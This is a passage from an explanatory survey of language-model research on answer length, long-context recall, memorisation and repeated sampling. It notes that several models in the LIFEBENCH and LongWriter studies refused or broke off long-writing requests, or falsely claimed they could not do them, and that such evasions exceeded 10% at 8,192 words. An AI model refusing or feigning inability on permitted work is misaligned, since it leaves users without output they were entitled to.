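The software can also cut an answer off. Developers who use OpenAI's models can set a maximum number of output tokens and choose stop sequences, which are strings of text that end the answer when the model writes them. Reasoning may count towards the cap, so an answer can be cut off while the visible text is still short. For one test with short answers, *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) allowed Claude models 256 output tokens but GPT-5.5 2,048, because GPT-5.5's reasoning tokens count against the cap. With a cap of 256, GPT-5.5 could have run out of tokens before it began to answer.

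A model learns when to write the end token the same way it learns everything else. Developers first train it on web pages, books and other documents, many of them very long. They then fine-tune it on example prompts with good answers, each followed by the end token. Training raises the probability of whatever token comes next in the example. If the end token nearly always comes after a few paragraphs, the model learns to give it a high probability at that point.

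### The 2,000-word ceiling of 2024

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much this second stage of training matters. They first asked eight models, four open and four proprietary, for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. They set the output cap as high as each proprietary service allowed, and to about 32,000 tokens for the open models. Every model reached a maximum of about 2,000 words. No answer reached the cap, and when the requested length exceeded 10,000 words, the average length fell because the models refused more often.

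To find the cause, the researchers fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on three versions of the same set of 180,000 example answers. They removed answers above a certain length from each version and then asked the resulting models for up to 4,000 words:

| Longest answer in the training examples | Share of the examples kept | Longest output of the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
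| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two versions differ by only 1.9% of the examples, or about 3,400 answers, yet the longest output doubled. The full set contained only about 180 answers of more than 2,000 words. GLM-4-9B's first stage of training also included much longer texts, so a lack of exposure to long documents can't explain the limit on its output length.

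This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can limit answer length, although it comes from one fairly small model. It is weaker evidence about the proprietary models, whose training examples are secret. Bai and colleagues suggest that the same limit spread from model to model, because developers often fine-tune new models on answers written by older ones.

### Teaching models to write more

If a lack of long examples causes the ceiling, adding some should raise it. No existing model would write them in one go, so Bai and colleagues built AgentWrite, a program that has a model write them in pieces. It first prompts the model for an outline that gives each paragraph a main point and a length of 200 to 1,000 words. It then prompts for the paragraphs one at a time, including everything written so far in each prompt.

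With AgentWrite, GPT-4o's longest texts grew from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. Its weights were the same, so the 2,000-word ceiling wasn't a limit on how much it could write about a subject. Requesting all the paragraphs in parallel, without the earlier text, lowered the coherence score by 6%, as graded by GPT-4o itself.

The researchers used this method to collect 6,000 answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words and added them to the ordinary fine-tuning examples. Models trained on the mixture could write more than 10,000 words in a single answer.

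Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, did without long example answers. They had a model with 32 billion parameters write several answers to each prompt and rewarded the better ones. A separate model estimated a suitable range of lengths for each prompt, and the part of the reward that depended on length was

- 1, if the answer was within the range
- length / lower end of the range, if it was too short
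- (maximum − length) / (maximum − upper end of the range), if it was too long

For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, so an essay of 1,350 words earns 0.5. Two other rewards covered writing quality and format. They included a penalty for repetition, because a model could otherwise reach the required length by repeating nearly the same paragraph.

Rewarding length removed the earlier limit on how much the model wrote, but did not give it good control over where to stop. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) found that LongWriter-Zero's stories were on average 2.2 times as long as requested and heavily repetitive.

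Answer length can also be changed without further training. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) increased the average length of a model's answers by 148% by adjusting the scores of certain tokens as the model wrote, to suppress those linked to known failures. Without this adjustment, when asked for a story in 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote an average of seven and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two.

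### Advertised limits and actual length

In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the advertised output limits of 26 models with how much the models actually wrote. They asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or for roughly as much as its limit allowed if that was less. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently wrote enough even in the longest tenth of their answers. Of the models that fell short, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and some Qwen models were held back by a low output limit. The others stopped well before their limits.

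Some of these models seemed unable to write that much. Others broke off early or claimed that they couldn't do the task. Such evasions became much more common when the request exceeded 4,096 words, and at 8,192 words they made up more than 10% of answers on average. Zhang and colleagues also saw refusals in a model that had not yet been fine-tuned, so some of this behaviour comes from the first stage of training. This qualifies the LongWriter explanation that fine-tuning sets the ceiling.

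Models also count their own words poorly. When the researchers had models report the length of their own answers, the models tended to overestimate long ones. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the length requested in the prompt even when its answer had a different length. Overestimating could make a model stop too early, though nobody has shown that the reported number affects when a model stops.

### What models wrote in 2026

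The 2,000-word ceiling no longer holds for the leading models. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-4o wrote 1,241 words on average and Grok-4 wrote 2,765, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929 and GPT-5 9,050.

Rajendhran and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of lengths. These figures are the words written as a percentage of the words requested:

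| Model | 1,000–2,000 words requested | 4,000–6,000 | 8,000–12,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 152% | 126% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106% | 120% | 109% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 126% | 93% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 121% | 86% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 101% | 64% | 36% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could write about 10,000 words in one answer. Gemma 4 31B levelled off at about 3,000 to 4,000 words, no matter how many more it was asked to write. This looks like the same kind of limit that older models had, but higher.

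The proprietary models in this experiment were typically limited to 16,384 output tokens. A 12,000-word story takes about 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, so the cap may have shortened some of the longest stories. The cap is less likely to explain why Gemini 3 Flash's stories were short. At 37% of the requested length, they would take at most about 7,400 tokens, leaving more than half the cap unused unless hidden reasoning took up the rest.

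*StoryScope* (2026) reports a similar split across more than 10,000 prompts with an average target of 6,242 words. GPT-5.4 averaged 6,651 words and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 6,817, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 wrote about half the target. But large errors in both directions can cancel out in an average. Fewer than 10% of GPT-5.4's stories came within 10% of the requested length, compared with 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

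More recent models also differ in answer length on the same task. In *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning, graders read only the first 3,000 words of each brief. GPT-6 Astra's 50 briefs all had between 2,146 and 2,504 words. Claude Opus 5 averaged 3,654 words and went over 3,000 in 27 of 30 briefs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4,701. All these lengths are a small fraction of the models' output limits, so they reflect how each model responds to the task.

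These tests mostly involve fiction, where a model can invent as much as it needs. They show that several current models can keep writing for 10,000 words, but a model asked for that many on a minor historical figure may run out of facts long before the end.

### Predicting length before the first word

If models learn how long different kinds of answer should be, some trace of the expected length might exist before they start writing. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe to predict the number of tokens in an answer from a model's activations at the last token of the prompt. As a baseline, they always guessed the median answer length for each data set.

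The probe did better than the baseline in every test. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, the probe's average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for the baseline. On five sets of ordinary questions and problems, its error was 57% to 88% of the baseline's. No method could predict the length perfectly from the prompt, because a model writes answers of different lengths to the same question. When the researchers had Llama answer each mathematics problem ten times, a typical answer differed from the median of the others by 35 tokens.

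A second probe estimated how many tokens were still to come at each point in the answer. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" in the middle of a mathematics problem, usually a sign that it was about to revise its work, the estimate rose by 73 tokens on average. The network may represent that more work is coming, or the probe may just have learned to associate the word "Wait" with longer answers.

A probe can find information that the model itself never uses, so Merzouk and colleagues avoid saying that the model "plans" the length of its answer. Researchers do use the word for some similar results, such as a model choosing a rhyme before it writes the line. The answer's length is also partly predictable from the question alone, since a simple statistical method that used only the prompt's length and wording achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the baseline.

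The researchers therefore tested whether the information could affect the answer. They changed Llama's activations along the direction the probe had found. Its average answer, normally 227 tokens, became as short as 155 or as long as 283. So this direction can influence length, at least in one model on one set of problems. But they didn't try random directions for comparison or measure whether the longer and shorter answers were still correct.

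The experiments also excluded any answer that reached 1,024 tokens, including about a third of Llama's answers to one set of long problems. The results can't explain why GPT-4o stops near 2,000 words. They are consistent with the idea that a model associates different questions with different lengths, but they don't show whether it uses that association to decide when to stop.

### How developers shape length

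Developers also influence length on purpose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out publicly how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version, lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the default behaviours. These aims can conflict when a question asks for a list, since a thorough answer would give every item while an efficient one might give only the best-known few.

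OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the Model Spec is partly a target, which the company uses to train and evaluate models, and that current models don't follow it perfectly. The rule is therefore good evidence that OpenAI has wanted to limit length through training, but it doesn't show how much shorter the training makes answers.

Users and developers can adjust answer length. OpenAI recommends clear instructions and examples, and offers settings for verbosity and the amount of reasoning. These methods change what the model writes, whereas a cap on output tokens only cuts the answer off. OpenAI gives cost, speed and relevance as reasons for wanting shorter answers.

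Preference training can change the length of a model's answers without anyone intending it. People or another model compare answers, and the developers train the model to write more like the preferred ones. If the graders tend to favour longer answers regardless of content, the model becomes wordier. If they subtract points for every flaw, short answers have an advantage because there is less in them to get wrong.

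Rajendhran and colleagues ran into this second problem when they trained a small model to write stories. Their grader subtracted points for faults such as clichés and weak dialogue, so very short stories could get inflated scores. To correct for this, they multiplied the reward by

max(0.15, √(words written / words requested))

A story a quarter of the requested length then kept only half its reward. A heavier direct penalty for missing the target length often made training unstable.

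Prediction itself can also create a bias towards short text, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. He et al. cite work from 2019 in which translation models scored an empty translation higher than any other. Chatbots largely avoid this problem because their software picks one token at a time instead of searching for the most probable complete answer.

### Does trained brevity hide knowledge?

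Since training affects where a model stops, it might also keep the model from stating facts that it has stored. Longer answers from a retrained model, or from one asked for more, would support this claim only if they added correct facts that were already in the model's original weights. This is hard to establish with the LongWriter method because GPT-4o wrote the new training examples, and a smaller model could learn new facts from them as well as learn to write longer answers.

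Asking the same model for a longer answer avoids that problem. For example, GPT-4o's 500-word biographies contained many true facts that its 100-word ones left out. But the prompt set the shorter length, so this result doesn't show what the model leaves out because of its training.

AgentWrite comes closer to showing that short answers leave out facts a model has learned, because GPT-4o on its own tended to write no more than about 2,000 words. When the program made it write more, its grade for breadth and depth rose by 5%, while its grades for coherence and clarity fell by 2%. However, GPT-4o itself did the grading, and Bai and colleagues didn't count the separate facts in the texts or check them against sources. They also noticed that the longer texts sometimes repeated earlier paragraphs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward for good writing doesn't cover detailed factual accuracy,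 so LongWriter-Zero's longer answers are no better evidence that short answers leave out learned facts.

There is therefore good evidence that a short answer can omit facts that a model would state if asked for more. These studies have not shown that training a model to be brief makes facts hard to obtain even when a user asks for them. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same prompts about invented subjects, one with short answers and the other with long ones. They would then give both copies list questions about real subjects, with complete answer keys. If the copy trained on long answers listed more correct items, the researchers could tell the other copy to continue. If it then caught up, its training would only have made it stop early. If it still listed fewer correct items, training it to be brief would have affected recall itself.

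## Does a longer context help or hinder the use of learned knowledge?

The text in a prompt can help or hinder a model's recall of a fact it has learned. A passage that resembles the one in which the model learned the fact works as a cue, as the Wikipedia passages did in WikiProfile. Other text may interfere with recall, because it suggests a different answer or because there is so much of it. Most research on long prompts tests whether models can use facts that the prompt contains, not whether the prompt interferes with recall. A model that overlooks a clause in a long contract may still easily name the capital of Mongolia.

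### Longer passages as cues

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested how much of a passage a model must be given to reproduce the rest word for word. They used the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. They gave a model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and generated a continuation by choosing the most probable token at every step. If the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly, they counted the passage as memorised.

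The 6-billion-parameter model continued 33% of the passages correctly when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Guessing explains little of this. GPT-2, which had learned from a different collection, completed only about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

Carlini and colleagues deliberately included many passages that occur hundreds of times in the training text, so these percentages are not shares of that text. They also drew a new set of passages for each length instead of shortening the same ones. A text that recurs word for word for 500 tokens may be a software licence or a legal notice, which could be easier to memorise than shorter repeated passages. Part of the rise from 33% to 65% may therefore come from the choice of passages.

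Requiring the most probable continuation to match the original text exactly is also a harsh test. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, another open model. The most probable token was correct for the first 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the software picked a different one and the rest of the text no longer matched. If the software had picked the correct token there, the most probable token would have been correct at every remaining step. When the software instead picked tokens at random in proportion to their probability, from the 40 most likely at each step, the whole passage had a 16.2% chance of appearing.

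Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. If one attempt produces the exact continuation with probability q, the number of attempts n needed to see it at least once with probability p is

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For the Pythia example, 14 attempts give a 90% chance.

A longer cue can raise this probability, but not without limit. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that a longer prompt can extract only text the model has already memorised. The gain also depends on the continuation. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), longer prompts helped less when the continuation was a four-token name than when it was 50 tokens of text, probably because many of the names, such as "United States of America", are so common that a model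 can produce them without a special cue. Answers to factual questions are usually short names too, so experiments with long passages may overstate how much a longer cue helps with well-known facts.

### What happens when other text comes first

Users rarely prompt a model with only a passage from its training text. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, measured what happens when a document precedes such a passage. They gave three open models the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each of 50,000 random web passages from the Pile and computed the probability of the next 32 tokens. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability exceeded about 1 in 9 million, an average of 61% per token.

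Each model saw every passage alone, after the most closely related document in a collection of 67,655, and after the least related one. The changes below are for the median passage, among those that counted as memorised in at least one of these conditions. They are converted from the paper's logarithms:

| Model | Tokens of the passage shown | Memorised passages | Change in probability, unrelated document instead of none | Change in probability, related document instead of unrelated |
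| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 318 | −29% | −71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | 858 | −3% | −4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 131 | −21% | −53% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 128 | 645 | −1% | +1% |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 69 | −64% | −47% |
| Falcon 7B | 128 | 617 | +21% | −6% |

With a short cue, an unrelated document made the right continuation less likely, and a related one made it even less likely. With 128 tokens of the passage, adding a document made little difference in Llama and OLMo, and an unrelated one made the right continuation somewhat more likely in Falcon.

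Strongly memorised passages almost never dropped below the threshold for counting as memorised, whatever came before them. Nearly all the changes were in passages close to the threshold. More of these fell below it than rose above it, but some counted as memorised only when a document came first. The preceding text therefore matters mainly for what a model has memorised weakly.

The main experiment compared one document with none, so it doesn't show whether ten documents would do more harm than one. Satvaty and colleagues also found that all three models reproduced much less memorised text when the start of a passage appeared in a user's message and the model had to write the rest as its reply. In a chatbot, this format may weaken the cue more than an unrelated document would.

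### Finding and using facts in a long prompt

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt and make better use of information at the beginning and end.

*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examines why three small open models fail on long contexts. In one task, the model received 100 pairs of random strings and had to give the partner of one string. In another, it received 30 documents and had to answer a question whose answer appeared in only one of them. The researchers trained a probe on each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which pair or document the model needed.

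For the random strings, a probe could always locate the right pair almost perfectly from at least one layer, even when the model gave a wrong answer or responded that the string wasn't there. The researchers call this "know but don't tell". The model answered correctly more often when the probe worked best at an earlier layer.

This resembles the hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*, but here the information is in the prompt rather than the weights. The probe's task is also easier than the model's, because the probe only has to pick one of 100 positions, while the model has to copy out a long random string. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may represent a passage's location without being able to use its contents.

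### Does length alone do harm?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of failing to find the right passage. They took short problems from tests of arithmetic, mathematics, programming and general knowledge, split each into the evidence needed to solve it and the question, and put up to about 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two.

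The paper reports losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models, at context lengths well within the limits their developers claim. To check that the models could still find the evidence, the researchers asked two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to repeat the evidence and question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems, but its accuracy on the problems had dropped by 24.2%.

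The researchers then removed the distraction in stages. They first replaced the essays with spaces. For Llama and Mistral, they also masked the inserted tokens so that the network could not attend to them at all. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens inserted:

| Model | Inserted tokens | Adding three numbers | Mathematics | General knowledge | Programming |
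| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | masked | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B | masked | −34.0 | −15.1 | −11.8 | −7.9 |
| GPT-4o | spaces | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | spaces | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | spaces | −4.8 | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |

Masked tokens can't distract a model, so the losses in the first two rows must come from the greater distance between evidence and question. The commercial models mostly lost much less. Claude is the exception, but its general knowledge score fell to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It must often have failed to choose an option, which is a different problem from not knowing the answer. Claude's results for addition and programming are identical at every length, so one set is probably a copying error.

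The title's "perfect retrieval" is a little too strong. The models repeated the evidence in one run and solved the problem in another, so a model that found the evidence when told to may still have missed it when answering. Du and colleagues' remedy fits this reading. They had a model write out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem from a new, short prompt containing only that evidence and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score on mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. On a standard test of long prompts, where GPT-4o already did well, it raised the score by up to 4 points.

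Most of these problems contain everything needed to solve them, so they test how well a model uses its prompt. The general knowledge problems come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and usually need facts the model has learned. Llama's 21-point loss is therefore some evidence that length can hinder the use of learned knowledge in a small model. But the inserted tokens separated the description of each problem from the question and its options, so Llama may have had the facts available and failed to connect the two parts.

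### How position encoding can cause failures

Attention works by giving each earlier token a score, and tokens with higher scores have more influence on what the model computes next. Most current open models make this score depend on distance through rotary position embedding, or RoPE. RoPE treats the numbers that represent a token as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly and others very slowly. The score between two tokens that are m tokens apart is then a sum of waves:

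S(m) = Σ aₙ cos(m ωₙ + φₙ), with ωₙ = B^(−n/h)

Here aₙ and φₙ depend on the two tokens, h is the number of pairs, n runs from 0 to h − 1, and B is a constant that the developers choose. In a typical setup with Llama 3's value of B, the fastest pair turns more than 5,200 times over 32,768 tokens, and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, describe two possible failures. In a semantic reversal, distance alone changes which of two words gets the higher score. For example, "France" might score higher than "chair" for the word "country" when both are close to it, but lower at some greater distance. In positional insensitivity, moving a word by one token changes its score too little for the model to tell neighbouring positions apart.

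The fast waves help a model tell neighbouring positions apart, but they also make the scores fluctuate, which causes reversals. Weakening them reduces reversals but makes the model less precise about position. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, there is a context length beyond which at least one of these failures must affect a given preference between two words. The theorem applies to a single attention head, one of the many units that compute attention scores in parallel. Different heads can specialise, so the theorem doesn't set a maximum context length for a whole model. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) had earlier linked B, in theory, to the length a model can handle. With an unsuitable value of B, a model could still predict the next token well but not retrieve information from far back.

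Wu and colleagues then measured both weaknesses in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 49 long-context tasks. Reasoning tasks were mostly prone to reversals, and tasks that involved finding one of several similar items were mostly prone to positional insensitivity. Strengthening or weakening the fast waves according to the task, without further training, improved accuracy on 63% of the tasks for Qwen and 65% for Llama. The largest gains were 20 and 25 percentage points. These figures are too optimistic because the researchers tried several settings for each task and reported the best result on the same examples, so some settings would have come out ahead by luck.

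Position encoding plausibly explains the losses with masked tokens, where only the distance changed, but it can't explain all the harm Du and colleagues found. When they put the spaces before the evidence, so that evidence and question stayed next to each other, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. RoPE depends only on the distance between two tokens, so the added spaces should have little or no effect on the scores it assigns between evidence and question. The spaces more likely did harm by drawing attention away from the problem.

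The words of a closed-book question stay close together however much text comes before them, so position encoding gives little reason to expect that a model will fail to recall a learned fact when asked at the end of a long prompt. Competition for attention might still cause such failures.

### When the prompt makes models ignore what they know

Even a short text can keep a model from using a fact it has learned. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first checked which facts a model could state, then asked questions that required combining one of those facts with new information in the prompt. In their simplest example, they tell the model that the invented Z-man was born on Earth and ask for the planet's shape.

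The models often behaved as if the prompt contained everything they were allowed to use. On questions about biology, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 24% of the time without the new information and 63% with it, even though it then had what it needed to answer. When the researchers told it that the information was not sufficient and it should use its own knowledge, the share fell back to 24%. GPT-4o's share went from 36% to 60% and then to 27%. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, chose "unknown" less often once it had the new information.

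The questions were about invented species, so many answers given without the new information must have been guesses. The rise in "unknown" therefore doesn't measure how many facts the models stopped recalling. The effect of the instruction is more informative because the instruction gave the models no new facts, so much of their reluctance came from how they understood the task. This kind of suppression depends on what the prompt contains and asks for, and a few sentences are enough to cause it.

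Another test is to give a model a prompt that contradicts a fact it has learned, such as one that names the wrong author for a book, and see whether it repeats the prompt's answer or gives the learned one. A model may repeat the prompt's answer because it has no other answer to give, so researchers also need to ask the question without the contradiction. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested each model on 2,146 prompts that contradicted a fact, and found that small models could rarely or never name the right book author or company founder even without the contradiction. Their preference for the prompt's answer therefore shows little about how they weigh the prompt against learned facts. They did prefer the right answer to a random wrong one at least half the time, but guessing would also be right half the time.

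### Longer prompts and greater reliance on the weights

In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) studied how such conflicts change as the prompt gets longer. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B questions about people and works, wording each question in several ways. They kept only the questions that a model always answered the same way, which left 300 for each model. One question asked for the occupation of Wang Nan, a name shared by several Chinese athletes, and Mistral consistently answered "table tennis player".

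The researchers then gave each model a short passage surrounded by increasing amounts of irrelevant text. The passage either agreed with the model's answer or described another person of the same name, such as a speed skater. Both models did better when the passage agreed with what they had learned, and this advantage grew as the prompt got longer, to as much as 10 points for Llama. When the passage disagreed, the models gave the learned answer more often in longer prompts.

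The models relied more on what they had learned as the context grew, which complicates the claim that long contexts suppress learned knowledge. If length mainly made it harder to recall facts from the weights, the models should have relied more on the passage or given answers that matched neither source. The most likely explanation is that the irrelevant text made the passage harder to find or use, as in the other studies of long prompts, so the models fell back on learned knowledge. This could happen without any improvement in recall, as long as the added length impaired recall less than it impaired use of the passage.

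Recall might even have got worse. Fu and colleagues counted only answers that matched the passage or the learned fact. Suppose that, out of 100 answers to a short prompt, 80 match the passage, 10 match the learned fact and 10 match neither, and that with a long prompt the numbers are 40, 8 and 52. The learned fact's share of the counted answers then rises from 11% to 17%, although the model recalled it less often. If the published figures are shares of this kind, they measure the balance between the passage and learned knowledge, but not how recall itself changes.

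### Asking known questions after unrelated text

A more direct test would be to ask closed-book questions at the end of increasingly long prompts that contain nothing relevant to the answers. If accuracy fell steadily as the prompts grew, length would be hindering recall. If it stayed level, the failures in other studies would mostly be failures to use information in the prompt.

Fu and colleagues ran a version of this test, using questions that their two models had answered consistently and replacing the passage with entirely irrelevant text of various lengths. They report that, as the text grew, the models ignored it and answered from what they had learned. This is evidence against a general loss of recall in long prompts.

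The same experiment shows that attention to the prompt can compete with recall. The researchers repeated it with STRING, a method that replaces large distances between tokens with smaller ones that were more common in training. STRING made the models better at using relevant passages in long prompts. But when the text was irrelevant, it lowered their accuracy, because they tended to take answers from the text even though their weights, which STRING does not change, still held the right ones.

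These results cover only facts that two fairly small models could state reliably in several wordings, and such facts are probably the least likely to be lost. In the experiments with memorised passages, the surrounding text mainly affected weakly memorised ones, and the same may be true of facts. Gekhman and colleagues saw accuracy drop with very long filler, which also suggests this, although the filler replaced the model's reasoning. A fuller test would therefore include facts that a model recalls only sometimes and compare unrelated text with text on a similar topic.

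Some tasks require a model both to recall what it has learned and to find information in the prompt. Fu and colleagues hid invented statements about people's favourite things in long prompts, then asked for the favourite thing of the person who wrote a certain book. The model had to recall the author to find the right statement. When the prompt also contained three such statements about other people, Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of 67% and the 70-billion-parameter version 72%. In the ordinary version of the test, which needs no recall, the smaller model scored 99%. These averages cover many prompt lengths but only five questions for the smaller model and two for the larger, so a single author unfamiliar to the model could have changed them a lot.

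A limit on answer length can make a model appear to fail at using a long prompt. With no other statements in the prompt, Qwen2.5 14B scored 54% when the researchers allowed 32 tokens of output and 93% when they allowed 64. Its answers often began with a claim that the prompt didn't contain the information, then gave the information. The 32-token limit cut these answers off after the claim.

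## Can many separate answers recover what one leaves out?

A fact that a model leaves out of one answer may appear in another. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so a user who repeats a question can get a different reply. A program can also ask about thousands of subjects and collect the replies. Both methods recover facts that a single answer omits, but they also produce more mistakes, which someone then has to separate from the facts.

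### Asking the same question again

Researchers measure the first method with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the measure comes from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The formula, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives it for a single problem, is therefore

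pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B a question about the Volvo B58 bus, it gave a correct answer, "Volvo", with a probability of 0.012. The chance of seeing that answer at least once is 11% in ten attempts and 70% in a hundred. But a user who asks once will most likely see "BMW", which had a probability of 0.761.

Pass@k never falls as k grows, so a rise alone shows little. The steepness of the rise depends on how the model's chance of answering correctly varies across questions. Suppose one model always answers the same 20 of 100 questions correctly and never the others, while a second model has a 20% chance on every question. Both have a pass@1 of 20%. With ten attempts per question, the first model still scores 20% and the second scores 89%.

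*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* recommends reporting scores at several values of k, the number of attempts per question, up to 256. This is because training can make a model more likely to answer correctly on a single attempt (pass@1) while reducing the number of questions it can get right in many attempts.

Calderon and colleagues took eight samples per question in WikiProfile because a single response is a noisy test of whether a model knows a fact. They required more than half of the answers to be correct, which is much stricter than pass@8, which requires only one. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of at least one success in eight, but only a 1% chance of five or more. The same eight answers can therefore support both the claim that a model can produce a fact and the claim that it doesn't know it.

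### Lucky guesses

A model that has stored nothing about a founding year can still guess it. If it picks at random from 50 plausible years, a hundred attempts will include the right one 87% of the time. On a four-option multiple-choice question, 16 random attempts will include the right answer 99% of the time. For this reason, *ProxyThinker* (2025) removed all multiple-choice problems from a mathematics test before measuring pass@k.

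The name of a spouse or an author is much harder to guess, so getting it right is better evidence of knowledge, unless the question reveals the answer, as it may have done with "Volvo".

The frequency of the other answers also helps separate luck from knowledge. If 1998 appears in 20 of 100 attempts and no other year appears more than three times, the model has probably stored something about 1998. If 40 different years appear two or three times each, the correct one is probably a guess. Pass@100 is likely to be high in both cases. *LUMOS* (2026) notes that the measure doesn't account for how the probability is distributed over the responses.

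### Choosing among the answers

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. For programming problems, a computer can run each program to check whether it works. A user who asks a factual question usually has no such way to check the answers.

The usual substitute is majority voting, which picks the most common answer. This works when a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. It would fail on the Volvo question, because "BMW" would be the most common answer however many times one asked.

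Trained selection methods may not do much better. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) sampled answers to a set of hard geometry problems and used a trained verifier to help choose among them. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, from 60.3% to 68.9%, but raised the accuracy of the chosen answers only from 37.9% to 38.0%. Using a larger model to generate the answers raised coverage by 2.8 percentage points and the accuracy of the chosen answers by 0.6 points, and the gain in accuracy could be chance.

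Experiments on factual recall show a gap similar to the one in geometry. In *Inside-Out*, the probe picked a correct answer for only about half of the questions whose samples included one. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues simulated a simpler rule that keeps only answers whose reasoning trace mentions facts, without checking whether they are true. The rule raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified and 1.5 on EntityQuestions, but this is only a small part of what sampling makes available.

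Some correct answers that the probe ranked first never appeared in 1,000 samples. Drawing more samples without reasoning also did worse than drawing the same number with reasoning. When a model is very unlikely to state a fact, changing how it approaches the question is likely to help more than asking again.

### Repeating an open question

Repeating a question may be more useful when it has many correct answers, because each reply can add something. In a side experiment for *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), Hu, Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini 100 times for facts about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who described a system of linked documents in 1945.

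Most of the replies fell into two groups, 52 with about 21 facts each and 32 with about 38. So the same prompt could produce nearly twice as many facts in one reply as in another.

The 52 shorter replies contained 1,116 statements, but only 79 different ones. Asking 52 times produced almost four times as many distinct statements as a typical single reply of this length. The true gain is smaller, because the count treats two wordings of the same fact as different. The researchers also don't say how many of the rarer statements were true. Still, most of the output was repetition, so a program meant to collect many facts does better to ask about a new subject than to repeat the question.

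### How GPTKB collects facts

Hu and colleagues' main project, GPTKB (a knowledge base built from GPT), did this on a large scale. Most tests of a model's knowledge start from questions that researchers have chosen, so they can't reveal knowledge that nobody thought to ask about. GPTKB instead draws its next questions from the model's own answers.

The process starts with one entity, a named person, place or thing. The researchers chose Vannevar Bush and had GPT-4o mini state what it knew about him as triples. A triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as

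(Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT)

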